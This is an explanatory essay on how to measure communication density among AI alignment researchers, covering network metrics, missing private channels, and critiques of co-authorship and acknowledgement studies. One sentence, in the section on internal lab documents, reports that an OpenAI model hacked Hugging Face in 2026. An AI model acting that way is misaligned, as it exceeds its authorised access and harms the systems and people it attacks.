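# Measuring how densely AI alignment researchers communicate when much of the exchange is private

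## What communication density is and what private channels hide

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people intend and do not cause catastrophic harm. Its researchers share ideas publicly in papers and forum posts, and privately in chat workspaces, draft documents, lab memos and conversations over dinner. Communication density is the fraction of possible pairs of researchers who communicate with each other. The measure comes from social network analysis, which represents a group as people and the ties between them.

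Good ideas spread quickly when researchers communicate densely, but in formal models of premature agreement, a densely connected group can also settle on a bad idea before anyone has tested the alternatives. People who fund alignment research or organise its workshops would like to know how strong each effect is in the field.

### The measures, on seven people

Measuring density requires first deciding who counts as a member of the network and what counts as a tie. Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, describes three ways to set the boundary for membership: by a formal criterion (such as employment at a safety organisation), by the members' own sense of who belongs, or by recording who interacts in some setting. The choice of tie also matters, because "wrote a paper together" and "commented on the other's draft this year" give different networks of the same people.

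In this example there are seven people, A to G, and a tie between two of them means they worked on the same text. The layout is from Kossinets, but the texts are invented.

| Text | People | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | A, B, C | A–B, A–C, B–C |
| Private document | C, D, E | C–D, C–E, D–E |
| Second paper | D, E, F, G | D–E, D–F, D–G, E–F, E–G, F–G |

D and E appear together twice but have only one tie, so the total is 11.

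With n people and m ties, density is 2m / (n(n − 1)). Seven people make 21 pairs, so 11 ties give a density of 0.52. Mean degree, the average number of ties per person, is 2m / n, because each tie has a person at both ends. Here it is 22 / 7, or 3.14. The largest component is the largest set of people who can all reach one another through chains of ties. Here it includes all seven people; A, for example, can reach G through C and D.

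Path length is the number of ties in the shortest chain between two people. Eleven pairs have a path length of one, six have a path length of two and four have a path length of three, so the mean is 1.67. Clustering is the chance that two people who share a contact also have a tie with each other. The network has 26 cases of two people sharing a contact, and in 18 of them the two also have a tie with each other, so clustering is 0.69.

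Density depends heavily on group size, so comparing the density of a small group with that of a large one is misleading. Kossinets studied 16,726 physicists who posted preprints on condensed matter between 1995 and 1999. They averaged 5.69 co-authors each, which gives a density of about 0.0003. Although that density is very low, 83 percent of them belonged to one connected component, with a mean path of under seven steps between members.

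### People, ties and whole channels can all go missing

Suppose an outsider maps the seven people from their two papers and never learns of the private document. The outsider has missed a channel, a setting in which people exchange ideas. The outsider could instead miss a person, for example if D works under no public name and appears in no record. Or the outsider could see every person and every channel but miss scattered individual ties, such as D–F and E–G. The table shows each case.

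| Measure | Complete | Private document missing | Person D missing | Ties D–F and E–G missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 11 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Density | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Mean degree | 3.14 | 2.57 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| Largest component | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Mean path length in that component | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Clustering | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Without the document, density and mean degree fall by 18 percent, which an analyst might dismiss as minor, but the structure of the map changes much more. C's ties to D and E were the only bridge, so the map splits into two cliques with no contact between them. Clustering rises to its maximum. Path length drops because the calculation now covers only the four people left in the largest component, not because people have grown closer. The D–E tie survives because those two also wrote a paper together.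 A hidden channel generally distorts the map least where the same people also communicate publicly.

The last column also has nine ties and the same density, but everyone can still reach everyone else, and clustering has fallen by almost half. Nobody could tell this field from the split one by density alone.

Leaving out a person can lower or raise density, because it removes possible pairs as well as ties. Removing D lowers density, but removing F, who has fewer ties, raises it slightly, to 0.53, even though mean degree falls.

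Seven people are weak evidence about a network of thousands. Kossinets ran the same kind of test on the physicists, treating their co-authorship data as complete, deleting part of it at random, and recomputing each measure. An error of up to 10 percent counted as tolerable. When papers were missing, mean degree stayed within tolerance until about 14 percent of them were gone, and clustering was too high. When authors were missing, the limit for mean degree was about 10 percent, but clustering hardly changed even with half the authors gone. Kossinets also simulated a survey with non-respondents, which loses the ties between any two people who don't answer. Mean degree then stayed within tolerance until 30 percent did not respond, and clustering was too low.

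So the errors in clustering run in opposite directions and may happen to cancel. Kossinets points out that an analyst who repairs only one kind of gap can therefore end up with a worse estimate than before. The thresholds apply less well to alignment research, because Kossinets deleted items at random, and researchers do not choose at random which conversations to keep private.

A record's detection rate is the probability that a real tie appears in it. Its false-tie rate is the probability that it shows a tie between two people who do not communicate. In the example, the two papers show 9 of the 11 real ties, a detection rate of 0.82, and no false ones.

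### The channels of alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) list most of the field's channels in *Understanding AI alignment research*: papers, a curated forum, formal and informal talks, semi-public manuscripts and notes, and instant messages. Their dataset draws on the public channels, including 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 preprints and 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews. How much an outsider can find varies considerably by channel.

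| Channel | Who can see it | Record it leaves | Public trace that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Anyone | Dated text with a list of authors | Co-authorship, thank-you notes |
| Public forums | Anyone | Dated posts and replies under account names | The exchange itself |
| Slack and Discord workspaces | Members; for direct messages, only the people in them | Message logs, some of which expire | An entry in a public directory |
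| Shared drafts | People the author invites | Comments and earlier versions | Thanks in the published version, if there is one |
| Internal lab documents | Staff, and now and then an outside evaluator | Company files | A paper or report that the company clears |
| Workshops and shared offices | The people who attend | The organiser's list of names | Programme, speaker list |
| Meals and private talk | The people present | Usually none | A thank-you note, at most |

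Papers yield a co-authorship network, which joins people who wrote a paper together, and an acknowledgement network, which joins authors to the people they thank for comments. Both measure communication imperfectly. Kirchner and colleagues found preprints with more than 60 authors, and a single paper with 60 authors produces 1,770 co-authorship ties, many of them surely between people who have never communicated.

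Real ties also go unrecorded, sometimes because they are strong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers outside academia told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that one reason they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues was that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

**Public forums.** The Alignment Forum and its larger parent site, LessWrong, hold the fullest open record of who answers whom. Co-authorship is of little use here, since Kirchner and colleagues found that most forum posts have a single author or a small team. The ties are in the comments, of which the Alignment Forum had about nine thousand by 2021, according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*

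According to the same FAQ, however, 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. Everyone else took part through LessWrong or submitted work for review. A map that covers only the members who could post without review therefore leaves out much of the field. Pseudonyms cause a smaller problem, because an analyst who cannot match an account to an author's name may count one person twice. One of the most prolific writers in the 2022 dataset, for example, appears only as "Diffractor".

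**Slack and Discord** are chat services in which a group keeps its own set of rooms. AISafety.com compiles a public directory of these groups, *In-person AI safety communities*, which despite its title covers online groups too. In the spring of 2026 it listed 25 groups that use Slack and more than fifty that use Discord. It marked three entries in the whole directory as invite-only. Many of the others are student societies or general discussion servers, so the directory is a poor guide to where working researchers talk, and a group with a private workspace has no reason to list it there.

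A directory entry shows that a workspace exists, but not who talks to whom in it. The site's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, gives the membership of the largest workspace, the AI Alignment Slack, as "thousands". If shared membership counted as a tie, 2,000 members would make almost two million ties, nearly all of them false. Only the messages could show which ties are real, and they may not last. On a free workspace, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*, members can see the last 90 days of messages, and Slack permanently deletes anything more than a year old. A researcher who gets permission to study such a workspace in December can no longer read the messages from that spring.

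**Shared drafts.** An author writes in Google Docs or a similar tool and invites chosen readers to comment. Participants in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* observed that these comments often never reach the published version. Some drafts are never published. The post *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes people passing documents through informal social networks when the work is too sensitive to publish, and its author knew of no infrastructure built for the purpose. Because the comments sit in separate files with different owners, even an analyst with everyone's consent would have no central log to consult.

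**Internal lab documents.** AI companies keep most of their research discussion internal and screen what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts, and that the prospect of a refusal discourages people from starting some projects. In that case, the public sees neither the internal memo nor the paper that would have named the people involved.

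Contact between a company's staff and outside researchers sometimes becomes public. In 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, OpenAI let staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work in its offices for six days, along with an employee of the safety group Redwood Research. METR later published a report, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote publicly that talking to METR had been his job, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can record his contact with METR with confidence only because of this dispute.

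**Workshops and shared offices.** Organisers announce events publicly but usually keep the attendee list private. Even a public list shows only who attended, and two people can spend a weekend at the same workshop without speaking. Kossinets also warns that people who attend events may be more gregarious than those who don't, so a network of attendees may not resemble the field.

Shared offices raise the same problem over a longer period. The AISafety.com directory lists FAR.Labs in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which houses several organisations and independent researchers. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* counts more than 100 in-person AI safety communities worldwide.

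Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, and Bay Area researchers whose close friends and partners work in their own office or at a leading AI company. Conversations at home or over lunch leave no record for an analyst to collect. The analyst can ask people afterwards whom they talked to, but Kossinets cites earlier studies in which people's recollections differed from their actual contacts.

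### A tie and what passes through it

All the measures so far treat a tie as present or absent, so two researchers who share a desk count the same as two who exchanged a single comment. An analyst can instead weight each tie, for example by the number of channels two people share or the number of messages they send. Counting channels, the tie between D and E in the seven-person example would have a weight of two. Without the private document, the weight would fall to one, but the tie would stay on the map.

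Density doesn't measure how much connected researchers communicate, which matters most for colleagues who already appear together in public. If D and E wrote one paper and then argued for a year in private documents, a co-authorship network would record their tie correctly but miss nearly everything they told each other. Full access to those documents wouldn't change the field's density, because the tie is already counted.

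Ideas also spread between people who have no tie. A researcher who reads every post on the Alignment Forum but never comments takes in many ideas from people who don't know this reader exists. If a tie is defined as requiring an exchange, such a reader has a degree of zero.

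## The view that public records give a usable map

Some researchers consider public traces such as co-authorship good enough to map a field, even though people who read without replying leave none. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, chose co-authorship because they think it shows full engagement with a colleague's research, whereas a citation is a noisy sign that one person has read another. The physicist Mark Newman similarly claimed in *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2000) that co-authorship by and large reflects genuine professional interaction.

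Public records also let other people check the work. Roytburg and Miller posted their code and filtered data, so anyone who doubts a figure can recompute it. Nobody outside a private Slack workspace can recompute a count of its messages.

Close private contact may also lead to a joint paper fairly often. Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, asked members of a multi-institution research centre whom they knew personally, then compared their answers with co-authorship records. Pepe concluded that small, local networks of acquaintances matter for collaboration. Rottenkolber, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The role of professional networks and institutional prestige*, followed 172,000 scholars through their first career move and found that they were more likely to go to an institution where their co-authors, or their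 co-authors' co-authors, already worked. So co-authorship carries some information about unpublished relationships, at least in academia at large, though neither study covers alignment.

None of these researchers treats the record as complete. Rottenkolber and colleagues call co-authorship a conservative proxy, because advisers, mentors and conference contacts often never become co-authors. Roytburg and Miller list journals, industry reports and influential preprints among their omissions. The researchers still hold that an incomplete map can answer some questions, depending on how much each answer would change if the missing ties were included.

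### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller asked whether AI safety researchers, who study how to control advanced systems and prevent catastrophe, work with AI ethics researchers, who study bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Most alignment research belongs to AI safety.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 machine learning, language-processing and AI ethics and safety conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords to narrow these to 11,831, then used a language model to read the titles and abstracts and narrow them to 6,442, with 20,690 authors. They excluded preprints, partly because these have not been peer reviewed and partly because many reappear as conference papers and would be counted twice.

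For the author network, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. This removed most newcomers, but it can't have broken a path between the people who remain, because someone with one paper has ties only to that paper's other authors, who already have ties to one another.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety, and combined the scores of each author's papers into an author score. In the resulting network, 83.1 percent of ties joined two people on the same side. To see whether chance could produce this, they ran two null models, a thousand times each. One keeps the network as it is and assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of ties but reconnects them at random. In both, fewer than one run in a hundred showed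 as much separation.

However, the labels probably inflate the figure. Authors get their labels from the same papers that create their ties, so two co-authors always share at least one paper that makes them more likely to have the same label. Imagine a field in which every author writes two papers, each with different co-authors, and a coin toss decides each paper's topic. Authors with one paper on each topic are assigned to a side at random. Nobody in this field prefers to work with their own side, but each co-author has a 75 percent chance of being assigned to the side of the paper they share, so 62.5 percent of ties (0.75² + 0.25²) join two people with the same label. Neither null model reproduces this effect, because both break the link between authors' labels and their papers. A fairer test, which the open data make possible, would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors'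 labels.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1 percent as ties between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be quite right. By their definitions, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors have a mixed record. Someone with only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because that paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. The ties between the two sides must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side.

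About half of the people who publish repeatedly have used the vocabulary of both communities. That may not mean much, since the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency". In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled by hand, the keywords had a false positive rate of 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers' labels still come from keyword counts.

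Interviews also support the broad finding. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts described a marked divide between safety and ethics, though some thought the two sides shared goals and differed mainly in methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), focus on connecting the problems the two sides study. They leave it to sociologists and anthropologists who do fieldwork to examine whether the communities themselves can connect. That seems sensible, because a map of papers can show that two groups seldom write together but not whether they talk.

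### How many hidden ties would change the findings?

Hidden ties are easy to find. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller thank three people for reviewing early drafts, but none of those exchanges counts as a tie under their method.

The two sides would probably still look separate if a good deal of hidden contact were counted. Of the recorded ties, 83.1 percent fall within a side, or 4.9 for every tie across. If cross-side ties show up in papers only half as often as ties within a side, perhaps because safety and ethics researchers talk to each other but rarely write together, the true ratio would be about 2.5 to one, and 71 percent of ties would fall within a side. The share would fall to 62.5 percent, as in the coin-tossing field, only if cross-side ties were detected at about a third of the rate of ties within a side. Nobody has measured either rate,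 but a gap that large would be surprising.

The finding on bridges is much more fragile. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors and found that 88.1 percent run through the best-connected 5 percent of authors, and 58.0 percent through the best-connected 1 percent. They conclude that exchange between the communities depends on a few central people. Their abstract says that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of bridging connections, but the detailed figures are for authors.

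A few hidden ties can overturn a result of this kind. Suppose there are two groups of ten people, everyone has a tie to everyone else in their own group, and a single tie joins the groups. That tie carries every shortest path between them. One hidden tie between two other people, one from each group, reduces the first tie's share of those paths to half, and a second hidden tie, between yet another pair, reduces it to a third. With both hidden ties added, the share of all ties that fall within groups drops only from 98.9 to 96.8 percent.

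A single tie matters far less in a network of 4,564 people, and hidden ties between existing hubs could increase the concentration. But cross-side ties between less prominent authors would create short routes that bypass the hubs. Researchers could find out how many such ties it would take to reduce the concentration by adding them to the published network at random and recomputing the shares.

Even without hidden ties, the null models undercut the finding. The top 5 percent of authors carry 88.1 percent of the paths between the two sides in the real network. That share was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, and 77.0 percent in the rewired network. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network having hubs, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also write that removing the best-connected authors hurts the real network far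 faster than the null models, but their figures don't show this. After 200 authors are removed, the top 5 percent's share falls to 50.8 percent in the real network, 47.5 percent with shuffled labels, and 18.3 percent in the rewired network.

The results on distance are mixed too. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6 percent for safety–safety pairs but 15.0 percent for ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics. By seven steps, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average pair within a side is no longer statistically significant.

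### A hand-picked corpus in one piece

Two social science PhD students, one of them Anna Thieser, drew a very different picture in 2026. For *What holds AI safety together?* they hand-collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, aiming to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, followed social media and the forums, searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers, and compared the result with four expert reading lists.

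The corpus has 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95 percent of the authors belong to one connected component. The students say this suggests "a generally densely connected community".

They also used betweenness centrality to find who connects the network. This measure is high for people who often lie on the shortest path between two others. Authors with affiliations at more than one institution make up less than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of the top quarter on this measure. Most of them moved between institutions in mid-career.

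Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions, but they ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for an institution whose partners are well connected. The students conclude that the labs are more insular. That may be true of their published work, but a lab that screens its papers and keeps its memos internal would look insular in this network even if its staff talked to outsiders every day.

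Readers on the forum where the students posted the study had doubts about the corpus. One thought 200 papers was quite a small number, pointing out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers alone. This reader guessed that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 to 500. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities look so central. Another reader suggested checking whether the results held in a much larger and less selective corpus. A third wanted the students to state openly that they had selected for a canon, since that choice shapes the conclusions, and recommended adding citations.

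The students accepted much of this. They agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and planned to try one eventually, though they had avoided keyword rules for fear of distorting a fragmented field. They also conceded that universities might appear central only because fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation, and they promised to look into it. They disagreed about citations. Thieser replied that citations are much more ambiguous than joint papers, and that the study concerned collaboration, not influence.

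They promised a follow-up post with corrected networks. The closest so far is *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology conference in August 2026 that appears to come from the same project. It repeats the claim that people with hybrid credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds but gives no new figures, so the objection about fellowships is still unanswered.

The way the students collected papers also makes a single large component likely, because searching for a prominent researcher's other papers adds papers that already share an author with the corpus. Roytburg and Miller foresaw this problem and gave it as a further reason for excluding preprints, which they could not have gathered without following the network they wanted to measure.

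A large component also does not show that a network is dense. Kossinets's 1,815 physicists, for example, could be connected by only 1,814 ties, which would give a density of 0.0011.

### Why one study finds insularity and the other dense connection

| | Roytburg and Miller | *What holds AI safety together?* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 200 from any source, 2015–2025 |
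| Selection | Keywords, then a language model | The students' judgement and expert reading lists |
| People in the network | 4,564 authors with at least two papers | All 1,815 authors |
| Groups | Safety and ethics | Universities, companies and non-profits |
| Main measure | Share of ties within a group | Share of authors in the largest component |
| Result | 83.1 percent | Over 95 percent |

The two results don't contradict each other. In the earlier example of two groups of ten people, 98.9 percent of ties were within groups, yet everyone belonged to one component because a single tie is enough to join two groups. The students also did not compare safety with ethics, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare companies with universities.

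The populations themselves may also differ. If over 95 percent of the canon's authors are in one component, then at least about 90 percent of pairs have some path between them. Among the conference authors, only 40.0 percent of safety–safety pairs can reach each other within seven steps. The comparison is rough because only the second figure limits the number of steps, but it suggests that the canon is more tightly connected than conference papers on safety.

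Neither population matches alignment research very well. The conference papers include a lot of work on jailbreaks and general robustness by people who may not think of themselves as alignment researchers, while the canon omits people whose work is recent or little known. Public data do not solve the separate problem of where to draw the field's boundary.

### Long author lists create false ties

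A public map misses hidden ties, but it can also be too dense because it counts every pair of co-authors as connected. A paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 ties, and one of them might join an engineer who ran one experiment to a lawyer who commented on one chapter, though the two may never have communicated. Kirchner and colleagues raised the possibility that some names on the longest author lists are unjustified.

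The effect can be large. In an imaginary field of 500 people with 1,500 real ties, the density is 0.012. If 50 of them, none of whom have ties to each other, put their names on one report, the density almost doubles to 0.022, perhaps without any new conversations.

A common remedy is to give each tie less weight when the author list is longer. The 200-paper student study weights each tie at 1/√(n − 1) for a paper with n authors and attributes the formula to Newman, although the version Newman published in 2001 has no square root. The difference matters for papers with the most authors.

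| Authors | Ties | Weight per tie with the square root | Total weight of the paper | Weight per tie without it | Total weight of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.33 | 15 | 0.11 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.14 | 175 | 0.02 | 25 |

Without the square root, each author gains a total weight of one from a paper, however many people wrote it. The square root raises that total to seven for each author of a 50-author paper, so papers with many authors still carry a lot of weight.

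Neither formula changes density, mean degree or the largest component, because these are calculated without weights. The figure of over 95 percent in one component therefore includes every tie from the longest author lists in the corpus. Roytburg and Miller weight ties by the number of joint papers, which favours people who work together repeatedly but doesn't reduce the effect of long author lists. To lower the false-tie rate, an analyst can exclude papers above a certain number of authors, or count a tie only after two joint papers. Either rule will also discard some real ties, lowering the detection rate.

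### Replies on forums

A forum reply is better evidence of contact than co-authorship of a paper with many authors, since the person replying has usually read the other's text. The open dataset *lesswrong 260509* contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments from LessWrong and records which comment each reply answers, so an analyst can tell a reply to the author of a post from an exchange between two commenters.

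Matt Brooks used posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 to build a comment network for the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI safety is one of several main topics. Each comment creates a link from the commenter to the post's author, so the network does not record exchanges between commenters. Brooks then ranked authors by PageRank, a score that is high for people who receive comments from others with high scores.

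Toby Tremlett ranked first, which Brooks finds unsurprising because Tremlett's job is to make the forum a good place for discussion. Vasco Grilo, who wrote 1,134 comments and often debates animal welfare, scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place. A ranking like this measures attention across a whole forum. To learn about alignment research from it, an analyst would first have to separate out the alignment threads, then decide how many replies count as a tie between two people. No one seems to have published a density figure for a reply network on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

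Kirchner and colleagues had much of the material for a usable map in 2022, but they mapped texts rather than ties between researchers. They counted articles and authors and sorted the articles into five topics. Their forum data stop in March 2022, so their map is now mainly of historical interest. It shows the field growing from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of alignment preprints in their dataset dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected their collection was missing papers, because they had extended an older bibliography by hand. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on the main AI section of the preprint server. Once they added the papers it found, preprints were growing as fast as forum posts. An analyst who had built a co-authorship network from the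 original collection might have concluded that alignment researchers were becoming less connected.

They also found that theoretical research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied research as preprints. A network built only from conference papers, like Roytburg and Miller's, is therefore likely to miss many theoretical researchers, even though they discuss their work in public.

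## The view that public records miss most of the exchange

Adding the forums to a conference network would bring in the theorists who argue in public, but it would still miss anything people write in private documents. A member of the LessWrong team, who posts as Raemon, thinks the best conversations end up in those documents.

Whether public records miss "most" of the exchange depends on whether an analyst counts comments or ties between people. Private comments could outnumber public ones, but if the same people exchanged both, a map of ties based on public records would lose very little. It would lose much more if many pairs of people communicated only in private, or if some people never appeared in the public records.

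### Private drafts in alignment

On 12 January 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked there why so much discussion was happening in private Google Docs (the author and date are from GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong). Dai had been invited to comment on drafts about AI safety, which quickly attracted long discussions, often with about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantive, and some came from people who almost never took part on the public forums. Dai thought this was wasteful, because authors leave comments they disagree with or have no room for out of the published versions.

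Dai preferred to comment in public and asked why others didn't. ESRogs guessed that people don't want to go on the record with an offhand thought, especially if they represent an organisation, and that they like attaching comments to specific lines. Another participant added that an invitation makes people feel their opinion in particular is wanted. Lukas Gloor wrote that polishing a comment for a public forum takes three to five times as long, which often removes the motivation to comment. Thrasymachus, who preferred private drafts, wanted to choose the critics most likely to improve the work and have them catch any embarrassing mistakes before it became public. Raemon added that public critics often miss the point, so the author must either argue about a side issue or appear to ignore them.

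Private drafts made some people more nervous. One participant feared that a poor comment would mean no further invitations, and had joined a couple of important unpublished drafts only after learning of them by accident. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had felt the same anxiety, though not strongly or often. The accidental discoveries matter for measurement because they mean even a well-connected insider could not list the drafts in circulation.

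This evidence is one person's observation from nearly eight years ago, with some replies, and nobody in the thread counted anything. Dai saw only the drafts that authors chose to share. Drafts sent to many readers were more likely to reach Dai, and they probably also drew longer discussions than drafts shown to one colleague, so the drafts Dai saw may have had more discussion than most.

The total volume also depends on the number of drafts, which Dai didn't estimate. If a draft attracts ten times as many comments as a post, private comments outnumber public ones when there is more than one draft for every ten posts. With one draft for every fifty posts, they make up only a sixth of the total, and either ratio seems possible.

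For density, the people who almost never post matter more than the number of comments. Suppose an author and seven readers all discuss a draft with one another, which makes 28 ties. If all eight also reply to one another on a forum, a map of the forum includes all 28 ties, however many comments the draft contains. If two of the eight never post, the map leaves out both of them and 13 of the ties.

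The participants' reasons also suggest that public records miss some people much more than others. Someone who worries about speaking for an employer will appear in public threads less often than an independent researcher. Tentative objections are probably easier to make in private, so a public thread may understate how much its participants have disagreed. On the other hand, authors tend to invite people they already know, and those pairs are also the most likely to appear together in public records.

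### Half of collaborations leave no public credit

Researchers who study other fields have tried to count the exchange that public records miss, which alignment researchers have only described. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about their collaborations and the credit each one had earned. The study also covered 133 publications, according to *The sum of it all* (Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues, 2016). About half of the collaborations earned no public credit and about a third earned only an acknowledgement, which leaves roughly a sixth that led to co-authorship.

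Two people who work together repeatedly have several chances to appear in the record, so the detection rate for ties is higher than a sixth. If every collaboration had an independent one-in-six chance of leading to co-authorship, a pair who collaborated four times would have a 52 percent chance of appearing in a co-authorship network, or 94 percent if the network also included thank-you notes.

The chances that each instance of help is publicly recorded are unlikely to be independent. Laudel identified six types of collaboration, each rewarded differently, so someone who always helps in a way that earns no credit will not appear in the record however often they help. A public record could therefore include nearly all the close working partnerships but almost none of the people who regularly give informal advice.

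Laudel's interviews could uncover collaborations that no document mentions. Most later studies are much larger but use only published acknowledgements, so they can show how much a co-authorship network misses but not how much is missing from all public records.

### What thank-you notes add in finance

The economist David Colander wrote in 1989 that much, if not most, of the debate about economic ideas takes place in workshops and working papers, or at an even earlier stage. Rose and Georg (2021) quote him in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*.

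To see some of that debate, Rose and Georg read 5,784 acknowledgement sections from papers in six finance journals between 1997 and 2011. They copied out the names by hand and matched 18,949 spellings to 14,787 people. They left out research assistants, editorial staff and anyone a paper's authors described as a non-academic. They also removed each journal's recent managing editors, because most authors thank the editor. The average paper had 2.1 authors, who thanked 8.3 people.

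Fifty-six percent of the researchers in the dataset appear only as commenters, so a co-authorship network of the same papers would leave them out.

Many of them are easy to find elsewhere, though. Lars Peter Hansen, who won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote none of these papers but was thanked in more than 20. The researchers Rose and Georg could match to a publication database published about 95,800 works over the period, compared with the 6,597 papers in the six journals. So the 56 percent is partly due to looking at only six journals. A wider co-authorship network would include many of these people, though it might still miss their contact with the finance authors they advised.

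People who only comment are also more likely to come from outside the field. Economics or business was the main field of 67 percent of those who only wrote papers, compared with 41 percent of those who only commented. A co-authorship network can therefore make a field look more closed than it is.

For each year from 1999 to 2011, Rose and Georg built two networks from the papers of that year and the previous two. One links only co-authors, and the other also links each author to the people thanked in the paper. The table shows both networks for 2011. Rose and Georg do not report the last two rows, which are calculated from their counts of people and links.

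| Measure, 2011 | Co-authorship | Co-authorship and thanks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,213 | 7,186 |
| Links | 3,306 | 33,630 |
| Separate components | 948 | 56 |
| People in the largest component | 654 (20%) | 6,932 (96%) |
| Mean path length in that component | 11.05 | 4.55 |
| Average clustering | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Density of the largest component | 0.0049 | 0.0014 |
| Density of the whole network (calculated) | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
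| Mean degree (calculated) | 2.1 | 9.4 |

A network based only on co-authorship splits the field into 948 disconnected groups. Adding acknowledgments connects almost everyone into one group. That group has ten times as many people as the largest co-authorship group, yet the average path between two of its members is less than half as long.

Rose and Georg describe the larger network, which adds thank-you notes to co-authorship, as less dense. They compare only the largest connected component of each network. The component with thank-you notes has about 32 times as many links but 112 times as many possible pairs, so its density is lower. The comparison also leaves out four-fifths of the people in the co-authorship network. When everyone is included, adding thank-you notes roughly doubles the density, from 0.0006 to 0.0013.

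Even that comparison understates the change, because the two networks contain different people. Among the same 7,186 people, co-authorship alone would give a density of 0.00013, and adding thank-you notes raises it about tenfold. The same papers can therefore show density falling to under a third, doubling, or rising tenfold, depending on who counts as a member. The tenfold rise is the most relevant measure of what a co-authorship record misses, because it keeps the membership fixed and changes only the ties.

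An analyst could also keep only the 3,213 authors and add a tie wherever one thanked another, which would show how many ties between them are missing from co-authorship data. Rose and Georg have published their data, so anyone could do this.

The density that includes thank-you notes may be too high, because the links have a direction. If A thanks B in one paper and B thanks A in another, that may count as two links between one pair. Mutual thanks are common in finance. In 3,179 of the 5,147 papers where Rose and Georg could check for them, the authors thanked at least one person who had thanked one of those authors in another paper.

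If every link had a duplicate, the true number of ties would be 16,815. Density would then be 0.00065, almost the same as in the co-authorship network, and the apparent doubling would disappear. Mean degree would still be 4.7, more than twice the co-authorship figure. Co-authorship therefore accounts for between 10 and 20 percent of the ties in the combined record. In Laudel's study, about a sixth of the collaborations led to co-authorship and another third to an acknowledgement, so the equivalent share is a third.

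Some of the extra ties may also be false. An author can thank a well-known economist for a single remark at a seminar, or in the hope of influencing the editor's choice of referees. Rose and Georg argue that such tactics do not explain their data, but they assumed that anyone thanked without a stated reason had helped with the ideas.

The fall in clustering, from 0.48 to 0.10, is weak evidence about how finance researchers behave, because coauthorship and acknowledgement networks define ties differently. When three people write a paper together, the coauthorship network links all three, which automatically raises clustering. If an author thanks two people, the acknowledgement network links each of them to the author but not to each other, even if they discussed the draft at length. If an author and seven readers all discuss a document with one another, the acknowledgements record at most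 seven of the 28 ties.

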